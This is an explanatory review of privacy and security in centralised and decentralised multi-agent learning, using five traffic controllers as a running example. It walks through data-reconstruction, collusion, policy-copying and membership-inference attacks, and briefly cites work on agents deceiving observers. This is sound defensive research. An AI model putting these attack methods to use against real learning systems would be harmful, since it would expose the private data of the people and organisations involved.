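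These results support Schroeder de Witt's claim that safe agents can form an unsafe team, but they provide little evidence about the effect of removing a server. All the teams in this comparison had a central coordinator, so the extra risk came from dividing up the work. In *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a review of 197 works on the security of language-model teams, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that a team's failure doesn't prove that interaction caused it, because the same agent might have failed alone. They add that the same design can raise or lower risk depending on the models, their roles and what needs protecting. Schroeder de Witt also allows that a team could be more robust than a single agent if its members can make up for one another's faults.

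## The case that removing the server removes the most dangerous attacker

A federated server has the powers that Pasquini and colleagues warn about in a neighbour, and has them over every agent from the first round. Unless the agents use secure aggregation, the server receives each one's update separately. It also supplies the model that each agent trains next. A malicious server therefore doesn't need well-placed links or colluding partners. The case for decentralised learning is that, on most communication graphs, no single member has these powers over all the others.

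### One machine that everyone must trust

*From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of both designs by Li, Yu and colleagues, explains that the server is a single point of failure. If it goes offline, learning stops. An attacker who takes it over can corrupt the shared model or leak sensitive information.

If the five traffic controllers used a server and it failed, they would all keep running their latest policies but could no longer pool what they learn. Without a server, losing C would split the line A–B–C–D–E in two, but A and B could still average with each other, as could D and E. On a ring, the four remaining controllers would stay connected.

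A server takeover is more serious than an outage. When Raynal and colleagues used the state-override attack to spread a useless model, the attacker had to know every message on the network, and the attack took up to 150 rounds. A malicious server could send that model to everyone in one round. It could also equivocate by sending different models to different agents, which federated learning prevents members from doing. Li and colleagues note that research on active attacks typically assumes an honest server and tests only malicious members. Evidence that federated learning resists dishonest members therefore does little to show that it would resist a malicious server.

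The advantage of having no server grows with the size of the network. In a network of 100 agents with four neighbours each, an attacker would have to control at least 20 agents to receive every honest agent's updates directly, because each controlled agent covers only itself and its four neighbours. In an unprotected federated system, controlling the server is enough. The advantage is much smaller in the five-controller line, where an attacker who controls B and D receives updates from A, C and E.

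### How much a curious machine learns

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, turned this argument into a calculation. They measured leakage by *mutual information*, which is the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about something hidden:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. If a gradient could take eight equally likely values, its uncertainty would be 3 bits. A message that narrowed the choice to two values would leave 1 bit, so it would reveal 2 bits.

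Ji and colleagues considered one honest-but-curious attacker and averaged the leakage over every position it could occupy and every other agent it could target. They assumed that the agents' gradients are independent and follow the same Gaussian distribution. Their Proposition 1 ranks four arrangements, shown here from most leakage to least.

| Arrangement | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
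| Central, no secure aggregation | Every agent's gradient |
| Decentralised, no secure aggregation | Each neighbour's gradient |
| Decentralised, with secure aggregation | One weighted sum of its neighbours' gradients |
| Central, with secure aggregation | One average of all the gradients |

The first two arrangements leak equally only if every agent is linked to every other, and the same is true of the last two.

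Without secure aggregation, the comparison comes down to counting pairs. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1) ways to choose an attacker and a target. Each of the *m* links exposes two of these pairs, one in each direction. Average leakage in the decentralised system, as a share of what a curious server sees, is therefore

2*m* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Ten agents with four neighbours each have 20 links, so the share is 40/90, or 44%. For the five-controller line it is 8/20, or 40%, and for 100 agents with four neighbours each it is 4%. These figures are averages. Among the ten agents, an attacker learns the full gradients of four others and, in this model, nothing about the remaining five.

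Secure aggregation affects leakage much more than the choice of graph does. In the same Gaussian model, an equally weighted sum of *k* gradients reveals ½ log₂(*k*/(*k* − 1)) bits about each of them. An attacker with four neighbours thus learns 0.21 bits about each neighbour, or 0.092 bits averaged over all nine other agents. In the central system, the sum covers all nine and reveals 0.085 bits about each. Secure aggregation does not protect against an attacker with only one neighbour, because the attacker can subtract its own contribution from the sum to get that neighbour's gradient.

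Ji and colleagues give opposite accounts of how extra links affect privacy under secure aggregation. They report that leakage falls as the network gets denser in their simulations of 10 to 50 agents, but when discussing their attacks on image data, they write that privacy improves as density decreases. The first account agrees with Proposition 1, because a sum over more neighbours hides each one better.

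The proposition is also compatible with the main comparison by Pasquini and colleagues. If the server is honest, a curious federated user receives only the average (last row of the table). A curious neighbour therefore learns more than a curious federated user but less than a curious server. Pasquini and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the user, and Ji and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the server.

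### Testing the ranking, and two objections

To check the ranking, Ji and colleagues ran gradient inversion against ten agents training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The decentralised attacker had four neighbours, and the researchers gave it the average of the other five agents' gradients. Reconstruction quality followed the predicted order. Images were clearest in the central system without secure aggregation and poorest in the central system with it. Without secure aggregation, adding links made the decentralised reconstructions clearer, until on a complete graph they were about as good as the server's.

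The proposition counts only what direct neighbours send, so giving the attacker an average for distant agents goes beyond it. Repeated averaging also carries information from beyond the direct neighbours. In *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) reconstructed data from agents several links away, though they agree that decentralisation stops any one agent from directly observing everyone's contributions. The 44% figure is therefore a minimum for a patient attacker.

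Ji and colleagues object that Pasquini and colleagues assume an honest server, although the lack of a trusted server is a main reason to decentralise. They also argue that the work implicitly assumes the attacker has no honest agents two links away. These objections are only partly fair. The membership tests do compare a decentralised member with a federated user, but they ran on graphs where most agents were at least two links apart. Pasquini and colleagues also compared a decentralised member with a curious server, and found that the member could recover a neighbour's gradient equally well if it heard from all of that neighbour's neighbours. Once the agents reach consensus, the member doesn't need those extra links. It and its neighbour start the round from the same parameters, so it can subtract its own from the neighbour's message. But a member can do this only to its neighbours, while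 a server can do it to every agent.

The other objection is to the membership test, which relied on a simple measure of the model's confidence. Ji and colleagues cite several studies that found this kind of test unreliable, and they got inconsistent results when they ran two membership tests on central and decentralised systems. Pasquini and colleagues had chosen a simple test because it needed little computation, and expected a stronger one to raise the leakage in both systems without much affecting the difference. The inconsistent results cast doubt on that expectation, so the size of the gap in membership leakage is uncertain. They don't affect the gradient-recovery attack, which depends on subtraction.

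### How a partial view strengthens differential privacy

The lack of a server has a different kind of benefit when agents use differential privacy. *Local differential privacy* holds even if the attacker reads everything an agent sends, but it requires each agent to add enough noise to hide its own value. For the same level of privacy, the error in an average over *n* agents is then √*n* times larger (ten times for 100 agents) than if a trusted server added noise once to the result.

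*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) suggested that decentralisation might itself reduce this drawback. If no agent sees all the messages, a guarantee against an attacker who sees them all is stricter than necessary. Cyffers and Bellet (2020), in *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization*, formalised this idea as *network differential privacy*. It requires only that the messages one agent sends and receives change at most slightly when another agent's data change, and it assumes that secure channels hide all other messages from that agent.

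Their simplest protocol passes a running total around a one-way ring. Suppose the five controllers want to add up their queue lengths over many laps. A adds its queue length plus some noise, B, C and D add only their queue lengths, and E adds its queue length plus noise again. Noise is added at every fourth step from then on. Between two visits to any controller, the total picks up the four other queue lengths and exactly one noise term, which protects all four from the controller that receives the total. Compared with adding noise at every step, the error is about half as large for five controllers and a tenth as large for 101.

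The protection fails if two members collude. For example, B and D can subtract the total B sent to C from the total D received from C. If C added no noise on that lap, the difference is C's exact queue length.

Cyffers and Bellet therefore studied a version in which every agent adds noise and then passes the total to a randomly chosen member. It tolerates a fixed number of colluders, and with about 20 or more agents it gives a better guarantee than local differential privacy. They used a similar random walk to train a model on housing data divided among 2,000 users. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained privately by a trusted central party, whereas training with local differential privacy failed to converge at the stricter of two privacy settings. But this version requires a complete graph, and agents must not know who sent them the total or who will handle it next. If they do know,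 the full gain requires a number of steps proportional to *n*², which Cyffers and Bellet say is rarely practical.

### Which pairs of agents benefit

*Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to gossip averaging. Each agent adds noise to its number once, and the agents then average as usual. The privacy guarantee differs from pair to pair because a distant agent receives the number only after others have mixed it with their own, whereas a direct neighbour receives the noisy number itself, so decentralisation adds nothing to the local guarantee there.

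According to the formula of Cyffers and colleagues, in a network of *n* agents, an observer that has exchanged *T* messages causes an average privacy loss *n*/*T* times smaller than under local differential privacy, or 20 times smaller with 1,000 agents and 50 messages. The best graphs have few links per agent but short paths between all of them, and on these the accuracy for a given average privacy loss nearly matches that of a trusted server. The advantage over local differential privacy largely disappears on a ring, where averaging takes too many rounds, and on a complete graph, where all agents are direct neighbours. Cyffers and colleagues acknowledge that an average over pairs of agents is not a proper privacy guarantee.

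The formula can also understate the privacy loss between distant agents when agents add noise only once. Suppose that the entries from the earlier example, 10, 4, 7, 1 and 13 for A to E, already include noise. B first sends A its entry, 4. After a round of averaging, B sends the mean of the entries at A, B and C, which is 7. A multiplies this by three to get 21, then subtracts its own 10 and B's 4 to get C's noisy entry, 7. C is two links away, but A has learned as much about it as a direct neighbour would. The formula puts C's privacy loss at this point at only a third of the local figure because it treats each message as if it carried separate noise, but the same noise appears in both messages and A can cancel it.

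Training is more favourable, because agents add fresh noise at each step. In *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025) developed a calculation that covers everything an observer can deduce by combining messages. They applied it to decentralised training on several networks with 15 to 271 members. Their upper limit on privacy loss was lower than that of the *Muffliato* calculation by up to a factor of ten for agents one or two links apart, and by at least a factor of 100 for those three or more links apart. The training method was the same, so earlier work had underestimated its privacy.

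These results support removing the server in large networks where most agents are far apart. On the five-controller line, only three of the ten pairs are three or more links apart. The results also depend on the noise, since decentralisation can only strengthen an existing guarantee. Bellet and colleagues say that decentralisation alone does not ensure privacy.

### Sending changes instead of models

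Besides gossip averaging, agents can learn without a server by treating training as one optimisation problem, with the condition that linked agents must end up with the same model. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed such methods in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*. Each link has *auxiliary variables*, numbers that push the two agents' models towards agreement. Each agent repeatedly fits its model to its own data and these variables, then updates the variables.

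The privacy comes from how the agents share the variables. They choose random starting values and exchange them once over an encrypted channel. After that, they send only the changes, unencrypted. An eavesdropper who sees changes of +2 and +3 knows that a variable rose by 5, but not whether it went from 1 to 6 or from 40 to 45.

Members know the starting values on their own links, so Yu and colleagues also considered a group of curious members who can eavesdrop on every other link. If the starting values are random enough, the curious members learn how each honest agent's gradient changes between rounds and the total gradient of each connected group of honest agents. Yu and colleagues proved that this setup never leaks more than a central one, but the comparison is weak because their central system sends every gradient unencrypted and does not use secure aggregation.

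The benefit also depends on the graph. Yu and colleagues state that the method needs at least as many links as agents. A star of clients around a server has too few links, and so does the five-controller line, which has four. A ring has enough, but if B and E collude on it, they cut A off from the other honest agents, and the "total" for A's group is then A's own gradient.

An attacker who sees only changes in the gradient can still recover training data from a simple model. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. If an agent has a single training record, the change in the gradient for the weights is that record multiplied by some number, and the change in the gradient for the bias is the number itself. Suppose the record is a queue of 4 cars and a wait of 30 seconds, and the changes are 0.4 and 3 for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Dividing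 the changes for the weights by 0.1 recovers the record exactly. In this case, the central and decentralised systems leak the same amount.

Decentralisation did weaken attacks on neural networks. In tests with 50 agents holding two images each, the attacker's reconstructions were worse than in the central system throughout training, and they deteriorated further in later rounds as the changes between gradients shrank. Membership inference was also less successful. The privacy advantage narrowed as more agents colluded, and it disappeared when only one honest agent remained.

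This does not refute Pasquini and colleagues, because they studied averaging and included active attackers, while Yu and colleagues studied a different protocol and only attackers who follow it. Li and colleagues found that most decentralised methods still use averaging. Their 2025 survey concludes that the choice between central and decentralised learning may depend on the system, the network and the threat. The survey's conclusion is not independent, because Qiongxiu Li co-wrote both the survey and the two papers that favour decentralisation.

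### Where the two sides part

The main disagreement is over whether agents can trust the server. If they can, a curious member learns less in a federated system than in a decentralised one, as Pasquini and colleagues' experiments and Ji and colleagues' proposition indicate. If they can't, and they don't use secure aggregation, removing the server takes away the one party that sees every agent's updates. A backup server would help with an outage but not with a dishonest operator.

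The answer also depends on whether average or worst-case leakage matters. A city concerned about its total exposure might welcome a fall to 44%, but that would not reassure the operator of a junction next to a compromised controller, because the controller could still receive that junction's full gradient.

Both the 44% average and the distance-based guarantees assume that attackers cannot choose their neighbours, but many peer-to-peer protocols let them. An attacker who links to every agent sees what a curious server would see, and no agent is distant from it.

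It is unclear whether a team without a server can resist dishonest members as well as a team with an honest server. An honest server can compare all the updates and limit suspicious ones, whereas a decentralised agent has to judge the few messages it receives. If agents can filter false messages nearly as well as a server, removing the server weakens security only slightly. Otherwise, removing it protects the team from one attacker who could control every agent but leaves it more vulnerable to many attackers who could each control a few.

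## What can be reconstructed from the messages agents exchange

When Ji and colleagues calculated average leakage, they counted an agent's data as exposed only to its direct neighbours. Designers of decentralised learning often make the same assumption. In *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025), for example, agents send their exact parameters only to immediate neighbours, which the paper describes as less vulnerable to attack than broadcasting them to everyone. El Mrini and colleagues tested whether distance in the graph protects data and found that an honest-but-curious agent can often calculate the private values of agents it never contacts.

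### Each message is an equation

The attack is simplest in plain gossip averaging, where each agent starts with a private number and nobody learns anything new. Suppose three agents in a line hold 3, 6 and 12, and the first is the attacker. The middle agent averages all three numbers equally. It first sends the attacker its own number, 6. After one round of averaging it holds (3 + 6 + 12) / 3 = 7, and sends that. The attacker then calculates

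3 × 7 − 3 − 6 = 12

which is the number held by the third agent.

Every message is a weighted sum of the numbers the agents started with. The weights depend only on the graph and the averaging rule, and El Mrini and colleagues assume the attacker knows both. They collect the weights in a *knowledge matrix*, which has a row for each number the attacker knows and a column for each agent.

| What the attacker knows | Weight of attacker's number | Weight of middle agent's number | Weight of third agent's number | Value |
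|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own number | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| First message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Second message | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7 |

The attacker solves these equations by row reduction, adding and subtracting multiples of rows until each is as simple as possible. Subtracting the first two rows from three times the last leaves weights of 0, 0 and 1. An agent is exposed if row reduction produces a row with a 1 in that agent's column and zeros elsewhere.

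Row reduction needs only the weights, so anyone who knows the graph can identify the exposed agents before seeing any data. El Mrini and colleagues suggest that designers use the knowledge matrix to audit a graph before adopting it.

On the five-controller line, with starting entries of 10, 4, 7, 1 and 13, B's first four messages to A are 4, 7, 6⅓ and 6⅔. The first is B's own entry. The second lets A calculate C's, the third D's and the fourth E's. Ji and colleagues' formula, which covers a single exchange, gives an average leakage of 40% for this line. If the controllers keep averaging the same numbers, each can soon calculate all the others' starting entries, and the leakage rises to 100%.

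### Which agents stay hidden

In some graphs, an attacker cannot recover every agent's number. Suppose the attacker's only neighbour is B, which is also linked to C and D. C and D have no other links and use the same weights as each other, so every message from B contains their numbers in equal proportions. If those numbers add up to 12, the attacker can learn the sum but not whether they are 5 and 7 or 1 and 11.

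El Mrini and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting which agents are exposed. In one of their examples, an attacker can reconstruct half of a four-agent graph, and adding a fifth agent exposes every agent. Adding an agent elsewhere can reduce exposure instead.

An attacker with more neighbours can usually expose more agents. The rank correlation between its number of neighbours and the share of agents exposed was 0.94 (1 would mean the rankings matched exactly), both in random graphs of 50 agents and in a Facebook friendship network of 148 people. Agents farther from the attacker were safer on average, but many were still exposed. The rank correlation between distance and successful reconstruction was −0.44 in the random graphs and −0.51 in the Facebook network.

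### When the agents are also learning

Training makes the equations harder to solve because every agent takes a new gradient step in each round, which adds unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that an agent's steps stay roughly the same from round to round.

Suppose the three agents in the line all start training from 0, and their steps are 2, 1 and 6 in every round. The middle agent takes its first step and sends 1. It then averages 2, 1 and 6 to get 3, takes another step of 1 and sends 4. The attacker subtracts that step to get 3, multiplies by three, and subtracts 2 and 1 to find the third agent's step, 6. But if the middle agent's second step were 1.1, it would send 4.1, and the attacker, still subtracting 1, would get 6.3, which triples the error from 0.1 to 0.3.

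The full attack treats each agent's step as a constant plus random noise. The attacker removes its own contributions from the messages it has received and finds the constants that best fit the remainder. It then uses gradient inversion to reconstruct training data from the recovered steps.

El Mrini and colleagues acknowledged that real gradients typically don't meet this assumption, but found that the attack works if the gradients change slowly. They therefore began the attack when the model was close to convergence and used small learning rates, such as 0.00001. When the learning rate was too large, they could not reconstruct the data accurately.

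The attacker also has to know the graph and the weights. El Mrini and colleagues argue that both are hard to keep secret, because collaborations (between hospitals, for instance) are usually public and every member knows its own weights. For traffic signals, a street map might reveal most of the graph.

One experiment used a line of 31 agents with the attacker at one end. When the agents trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, the attacker reconstructed informative images from agents up to 28 links away. With a small neural network and handwritten digits, the reconstructions were accurate up to 26 links away. In a 15-agent graph based on marriages between families in Renaissance Florence, most agents could reconstruct a large proportion of the others' images.

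Each agent in these experiments held only one image, which made the last stage of the attack easier. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, notes that gradient inversion from an averaged model becomes much less effective as the number of agents and the batch size grow. The knowledge matrix can undo the averaging across agents but not separate the records within one agent's batch, so an agent that trains on large batches may reveal its gradient without revealing any individual record.

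### Repeated secure sums

*Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) showed that colluding agents can sometimes get around secure aggregation and recover their neighbours' individual numbers by combining several totals. Suppose three colluders learn that X + Y = 7, X + Z = 13 and Y + Z = 8. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives 2X = 12, so X is 6, Y is 1 and Z is 7. The attack works even if the cryptography is perfect, because it uses only the totals that the protocol is meant to reveal.

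To see how often this happens, Dekker and colleagues generated random networks in which three colluders had 15 honest neighbours between them. They excluded networks where a colluder had only one honest neighbour, since secure aggregation gives no protection there. In 11.0% of the remaining networks, the colluders could recover at least one neighbour's number if the numbers stayed fixed.

In a further experiment, agents updated their numbers at random times. Among networks already found to be vulnerable, the colluders needed 8.8 rounds on average to recover a number. Their success depended on the links around them, and the size of the wider network made no difference.

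Dekker and colleagues also proved that the attack is impossible in a network with no cycles, however many agents collude. If the shortest cycle has 2*k* links, the attack requires at least *k* colluders. They therefore propose removing short cycles as a defence, but found that agents then needed more rounds to agree.

The proof does not establish that the five-controller line is safe, even though the line has no cycles. It treats each updated number as a new unknown unrelated to the old one, but in gossip averaging an attacker knows how the old numbers produce the new ones. Suppose the entries again start at 10, 4, 7, 1 and 13, B and D collude, and secure aggregation hides everything but the totals.

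1. B learns that A + C = 17, and D learns that C + E = 20.
2. After one round of averaging, B learns that A's and C's new entries add up to 12.
3. B and D know that A's new entry is (2A + 4) / 3 and C's is (4 + C + 1) / 3. Adding these and setting the total to 12 gives 2A + C = 27.
4. Subtracting A + C = 17 leaves A = 10, so C is 7 and E is 13.

Removing cycles protects agents only if attackers can't predict how the agents' values change. El Mrini and colleagues note that their attack still works under secure aggregation, with a slightly different knowledge matrix.

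*When Topology Betrays Privacy* extends the attack to colluders who don't know the weights. Weights are usually simple fractions, so multiplying them by a common denominator turns them into small whole numbers. The colluders use lattice reduction to search for whole numbers that fit the totals they received, then discard any that conflict with what they know about the network.

In tests with 10 agents, six of them colluding, the search found all the correct weights in 98% of trials, but returned them among about 1,500 candidates on average. With eight colluders, there were only about 18. The researchers had selected networks where the attack looked feasible. The attack requires at least as many colluders as honest agents in the part of the network under attack, and it recovers exact training steps only in the first round, when all agents start from the same known model. Keeping the weights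 secret should therefore still hinder a small group of colluders.

The work carries some weight in the dispute over decentralisation because three of its four authors, Yu, Ji and Li, had previously written papers arguing that decentralisation can improve privacy. They also found that adding noise to the totals prevented full reconstruction. When agents instead added noise to their own updates, the colluders could still separate the updates, and only the noise remaining in each one protected the data.

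Agents that compute a median instead of a sum can also leak information. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) proves that an adversary can learn which agent holds the median and whether each other agent's value is above or below it.

### Better mixing helps against one attack and not another

The membership tests by Touat and colleagues suggested that agents leak less when averaging mixes their models quickly. The speed of mixing depends on λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of averaging weights. If θ is the list of numbers that the agents hold, W is the matrix of weights and *m* is the list with every entry replaced by the mean, then

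‖Wθ − *m*‖ ≤ λ₂ ‖θ − *m*‖

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared differences. A smaller λ₂ guarantees faster mixing. For the five-controller line it is about 0.87, so each round is certain to remove only 13% of the disagreement. Joining A to E to make a ring lowers it to 0.54. If every controller averages equally with every other, λ₂ is 0 and they agree after one round.

Touat and colleagues measured what share of training records an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging at most 1% of other records. When each agent had two fixed neighbours, the attacker identified between 2.0% and 91.8%, depending on the dataset. When the neighbours kept changing, the range was 2.0% to 20.3%. A changing graph with 10 neighbours per agent performed about as well as a fixed graph with 25, and agents sent far fewer messages.

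Changing the neighbours helped less for unusual records. The researchers planted mislabelled examples, which models tend to memorise, and tested whether the attacker could find them. Changing the neighbours greatly reduced the worst leakage on one dataset but made little difference on most of the others.

Membership inference tests one model at a time, and mixing dilutes each agent's influence on that model. The knowledge-matrix attack instead combines many messages, and an attacker who knows the averaging weights can undo the mixing. El Mrini and colleagues note that extra rounds of averaging between training steps make their attack easier, because the gradients stay fixed for longer. Changing agents' neighbours may also expose more agents, since the attacker then receives direct messages from more of them. Neither team ran both attacks on the same network, so it is unclear how much mixing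 would give the best protection.

### Outsiders on a link

The attackers above are all members, so encryption doesn't stop them. It does stop an outsider who intercepts a link without having the keys.

*Privacy-Preserving Distributed Control for a Networked Battery Energy Storage System* (2025) shows how an outsider could infer each battery unit's internal state from unencrypted messages. The units exchange estimates of their average internal state. An outsider who reads every message and knows the graph and the averaging rule can calculate how much averaging should change each unit's estimate. Any other change comes from the unit's own state and so reveals it.

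Masking each agent's signal can hide it from curious members as well as outsiders. In *Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Average Consensus by Masking Reference Signals* (2026), curious members can't tell an agent's true signal from the same signal shifted by a constant. But the protection fails if the agent has only one neighbour or if all its neighbours are curious. The scheme would not protect A or E on the five-controller line, because each has only one neighbour.

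Wireless eavesdroppers may catch only some of the messages. Maity and Mai (2024), in *Ensuring System-Level Protection against Eavesdropping Adversaries in Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proved that such eavesdroppers can still learn the final result if agents send their current values and those values settle. An eavesdropper who catches one message in ten has only a 0.5% chance of missing 50 in a row, so it will eventually catch one sent after the value has settled. When agents reach consensus, one agent's final value also reveals the others'.

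Maity and Mai propose that agents send only the changes in their values. Suppose an agent starts at 0 and sends +5, +3 and +2. An eavesdropper who misses the +3 will think that the final value is 7 instead of 10, and later messages won't correct the error. If the eavesdropper knows the starting value and treats missed changes as zero, the formula for its average squared error simplifies to

(1 − γ)²D² + γ(1 − γ)Q

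where γ is the chance of catching each message, D is the total change and Q is the sum of the squared changes. Here D is 10 and Q is 38. An eavesdropper who catches half the messages has a typical error of about 5.9, and one who catches 90% has a typical error of about 2.1.

Someone who receives every message can add up the changes, as an honest neighbour does, so the scheme offers no protection against members. It also requires honest neighbours to receive messages more reliably than the eavesdropper does, because any change they miss leaves them with the same kind of error.

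### Rewards and other reinforcement-learning data

In reinforcement learning, agents' messages can reveal their rewards, because each agent updates its numbers using its latest reward before sending them. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018), which introduced the actor-critic scheme described earlier, argues that sharing an estimate of the team's average reward does not harm privacy. The paper reasons that agents never send their rewards directly, and that nobody can recover an individual agent's reward function from the estimate.

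If the update rule is public and B is A's only neighbour, B can calculate A's reward at every step from the running averages they exchange. Suppose A has just sent 18 and B has sent 24. A averages the two, giving its own number two-thirds of the weight, and gets 20. It then moves this number one-tenth of the way towards its latest reward and sends 21. B can also calculate the 20, so it knows that the change of 1 is one-tenth of the gap and that the reward was 30.

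In *Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2022), agents share noisy rewards directly. Each agent multiplies its reward by 1 plus a random number, and the agents then average the results over several rounds. The noisy rewards stay fixed during those rounds, as in the example with 3, 6 and 12, so a member may be able to recover a distant agent's noisy reward exactly. Only the noise would then protect the true reward, and it doesn't protect a reward of 0, which is still 0 after the multiplication.

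Noise also greatly reduces performance when agents share gradients. He and Anle added noise to the value-function gradients of simulated robots that were learning to move. With a noise variance of 0.001, their attack still identified 63% to 71% of the robots' actions. Raising the variance to 0.01 cut this to 10% to 14%, but the robots earned less than half the reward they had earned with almost no noise.

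Larger batches made the attack harder. In the video game Pong, where the agent learns from images, the reconstructions were often unusable when a batch had more than three records. For a hopping robot, whose state consists of a few numbers, the attack still worked well with batches of five.

Without the server that these agents used, an attacker would first have to separate the gradients of distant agents, which is possible only if the gradients change slowly. Separating them may be difficult while policies and traffic are changing. This difficulty does not arise when agents average noisy rewards, because the rewards stay fixed until the averaging is complete.

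## What observed behaviour reveals about an agent's policy, rewards and users

Encrypting the links between the five traffic controllers would hide their parameters from outsiders, but anyone standing at a junction could still see the queues and the lights. Because an agent's actions depend on what it has learned, a record of them can reveal its policy, its rewards, the environment and data it trained on, and the habits of the people it serves. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, identified one robot model's training data almost perfectly from the movements it generated. Most of this research concerns single agents, so applying it to teams takes some guesswork.

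### Copying a policy

An observer can imitate a policy by treating each observation and its matching action as a labelled example. A camera at C might record nine cars waiting from the east, two from the north, and a green light for the east. With thousands of such records, the observer can train a classifier to predict the phase from the queues. The copy will be reliable only in situations like those recorded, so one trained on a month of weekday traffic would predict poorly how C handles a football crowd.

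*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a more elaborate method of copying an agent, which trains two networks against each other. One imitates the target, and the other tries to tell the imitation from the target's recorded behaviour. The survey says researchers have made much more progress in copying supervised models than in copying reinforcement-learning agents.

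Inkawhich and colleagues (2019) examined how much an attacker needs to see. All of their "snooping" attackers saw the agent's states, and some also saw its actions or rewards.

| What the attacker sees | What the attacker trains a model to predict |
|---|---|
| States only | The next state |
| States and rewards | The total future reward from each state |
| States and actions | The agent's next action |
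| All three | Any of these, and the moments when a disruption would cost the agent most |

Inkawhich and colleagues studied agents playing four Atari games and judged each model by whether inputs designed to fool it also fooled the agent. Models that predicted the agent's actions did best. In every game, they were about as useful to the snooper as an agent trained in the target's environment, which a snooper cannot access.

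States alone were sometimes enough to infer an agent's actions. In the game Breakout, the next frame depends only on the current one and the player's move, so the paddle's movement reveals the action. An observer whose camera cannot see the lights at C could tell from the moving cars which approach had a green light. These tests show that the copies shared the agents' weaknesses, but they do not measure how often a copy would choose the same action as the agent.

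### Inferring rewards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an agent's choices. Suppose C multiplies the number of cars waiting on the side road by a weight, *w*, and serves the side road if the result exceeds the number waiting on the main road. It serves the side road when three cars wait there and five wait on the main road, so 3*w* is more than 5. It serves the main road when two cars wait on the side road and five on the main road, so 2*w* is less than 5. The weight therefore lies between 1.67 and 2.5, and further observations would narrow the range. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change any of C's choices, so an observer can learn only the rewards' relative sizes.

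Real agents don't always make the best choice, so one common method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that an agent follows a course of action with probability proportional to e^(reward). If it picks one course 73% of the time and the alternative 27%, the ratio is about 2.7, roughly e, so the first course's reward is about one unit higher. The method searches for the reward function that makes all the observed behaviour most likely.

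Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, tested three such methods on a simulated network of five agents that defended themselves against intruders. In one scenario, one agent did the important work and the other four were decoys with rewards 1% as large. The observer recorded every agent's states and actions, estimated the rewards, and attacked the agent that seemed most important. When the agents did not try to deceive it, an observer using a neural-network version of the maximum-entropy method chose the right agent in at least 99 of 100 runs.

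The observer only had to rank five agents, which is easier than recovering exact rewards. It also had 500 records of 500 steps each. A traffic signal that chose a phase every minute would take nearly six months to produce that much data.

### Reconstructing the training environment

Agents sometimes memorise the environment they trained in. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learned to cross a grid with obstacles and kept following the same route after the researchers removed the obstacles. An attacker can use this behaviour to recover the original map.

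Pan and colleagues trained agents on 20 random floor plans, each a grid of 49 cells. The attack starts with a set of guessed maps and works out the best policy for each one. It keeps the maps whose policies most resemble the target's, combines parts of them, makes small random changes, and repeats the process. On average, it recovered 95.83% of the cells, leaving about two wrong per map. Random guessing within the same time limit got about 15 cells wrong, so the attack recovered much more than could be inferred from the rules of floor plans alone.

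The 95.83% figure comes from agents that revealed the probability of each action. When the attacker saw only the chosen action, as someone watching a robot would, accuracy fell to 89.55%. In both cases the attacker knew the reward function and could ask what the agent would do in any position. A passive observer would have to wait for the agent to visit each position.

An easier task is to pick the training environment from a list. Pan and colleagues trained several policies in each candidate environment and measured how well each policy performed in every environment on the list. A classifier then used these scores to identify where a new policy had trained. For a simulated racing car, it picked the correct road friction out of five options 94.3% of the time. Pan and colleagues suggest that agents trained to cope with many environments would reveal less about any one of them, but they did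 not test this.

### Identifying an agent's training data

Membership inference can apply to reinforcement learning when agents learn from stored data. Pan and colleagues thought it did not apply to reinforcement learning, because agents gather new data as they train. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack on agents that learn from a private batch of trajectories. The attacker uses the trained policy and a starting state to estimate the probability that a particular trajectory was in the batch.

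Peng and colleagues studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained one, OpenVLA, on half of the demonstrations in each of four collections and held back the rest. To test whether a demonstration was in the training data, the attacker feeds its images and instruction to the model and measures how smooth the resulting actions are. The attacker expects smoother actions for demonstrations the model was trained on. For example, joint movements of 2, 3, 4 and 5 units change by an average of 1 between steps, while movements of 2, 5, 1 and 4 change by an average of 3.3, so the second demonstration is less likely to come from the training data.

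Peng and colleagues measured the attack's success as the probability that a randomly chosen training demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Random guessing would give 50%, and the attack on OpenVLA reached 99.9%. At a threshold that flagged none of the 100 new demonstrations, the attack found 97% of the training ones.

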